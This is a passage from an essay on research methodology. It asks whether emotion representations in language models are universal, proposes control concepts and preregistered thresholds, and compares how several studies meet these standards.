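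Researchers should run the same procedure on control concepts (professions, colors, animals and tools), with the same number of concepts and similarly common words in each set. If models agreed at .83 on emotions but .85 on professions, the arrangement of emotions would be universal only in the same sense as the arrangement of professions, because the models share word meanings in general.

Color is a particularly useful control because languages group colors more consistently than emotions. If models learn these groupings from their languages, their representations of color should also be more similar across languages than their representations of emotion. Professions are a different kind of control because they vary strongly along one axis, from low to high status, which might raise their agreement across languages as valence does for emotions. A fair comparison would remove the strongest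 axis from every set.

Before training, the researchers would publish how well a model must predict unseen text to count as competent, and they would later report every model that meets that threshold. They would also publish in advance how much agreement each claim requires. For instance, after removing valence, they might require agreement between models trained on different languages to reach 80 percent of the agreement between models that differ only in random seed. They might also require agreement on emotions to exceed agreement on every control set. These thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, but fixing them early prevents researchers from choosing thresholds that their results already pass.

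A result can pass a fixed threshold and still depend on a single layer. Hollowell preregistered several tests of how stable the geometry is across a model's later layers, and two passed. He then found that both results came from the final layer of the 27B base model. Without that layer, the effect of tuning disappeared and the effect of size reversed. A good plan would therefore also require the result to hold when any single layer is dropped.

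Researchers could try a smaller version first. The Pythia models that Trott used are public, come in four sizes, and were all trained on English with different random seeds. Comparing emotion vectors across seeds would show how much agreement to expect when only the seed changes, although even the largest model has fewer than half a billion parameters.

### How the main studies score

| Condition | Jeong | Hollowell | *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* | Reichman and colleagues |
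|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently trained models | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Separate training text in single languages | No | No | No | No |
| Several seeds | No | No | No | No |
| Different test texts for each model | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Held-out emotions | No | Yes | No | No |
| Thresholds fixed in advance | No | Mostly | No | No |
| No exclusions after the fact | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
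| Agreement beyond valence | No | Yes | No | Partly |
| Control concepts | No | No | No | Partly |

Hollowell gets only partial credit for different test texts because Claude wrote all his stories. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* also gets only partial credit for this because both of its models read both sets of texts. Reichman and colleagues get partial credit for exclusions because they left the worst distortion scores out of their averages but reported how many layers were affected. They also compared the order of emotions on the second and third components across models, which goes beyond valence if those components measure something other than valence. Their mathematics problems are a control for emotional text, but not a set of concepts with its own arrangement.

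Hollowell meets most of the conditions that depend on careful analysis, but he tested only one model family. Jeong tested the widest range of models but meets the fewest of those conditions. Applying Hollowell's procedure to Jeong's 12 models would fill several gaps without any new training.

No study in the table meets the two conditions about training text and seeds. Havaldar and colleagues did compare models trained on single languages, and found low agreement. Noise may explain part of that low agreement, but it is still a reason not to assume that agreement among models trained mostly on English will extend to separately trained models.

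### A looser use of the word

Researchers could reply that these standards are too high and that "universal" can reasonably mean a strong tendency with exceptions. Linguists speak of statistical universals, such as the tendency for subjects to come before objects, though some languages reverse the order. Olah's comparison with anatomy also allows exceptions, since snakes don't refute the claim that vertebrates typically have four limbs. Jackson and colleagues call their structure universal although valence was the best predictor in only 13 of 19 language families. If a single odd model refuted a claim of universality, hardly any finding about neural networks would qualify, and a useful regularity could go unnamed.

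This is a fair argument for allowing exceptions, but calling a pattern a statistical universal still requires counting them. Linguists can estimate how often objects come first because they have surveyed languages from many unrelated families. In Jeong's study, one of the six model families didn't fit the pattern, and leaving it out made the pattern appear to have no exceptions. Six families are also too few to tell whether exceptions are rare.

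When "universal" is used loosely, people may also rely on the claim in ways it can't support. Jeong suggests that if emotion vectors generalize, safety tools built for one model may transfer to others. An engineer transferring such a tool needs to know whether the new model is an exception, but may take "universal" to mean there is no need to check. Readers outside the field may also think the word means that models have learned the emotions all humans share, which is the sixth claim, when the evidence concerns the third.

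"Shared by five model families on English passages" would describe Jeong's result accurately. A study like the one above could justify a stronger claim. For example, it might find that 45 of 48 models trained separately on four languages placed held-out emotions correctly after valence was removed, and that they placed emotions correctly more often than professions or colors. Calling that a statistical universal of language models would be reasonable if the count still included the other three models.
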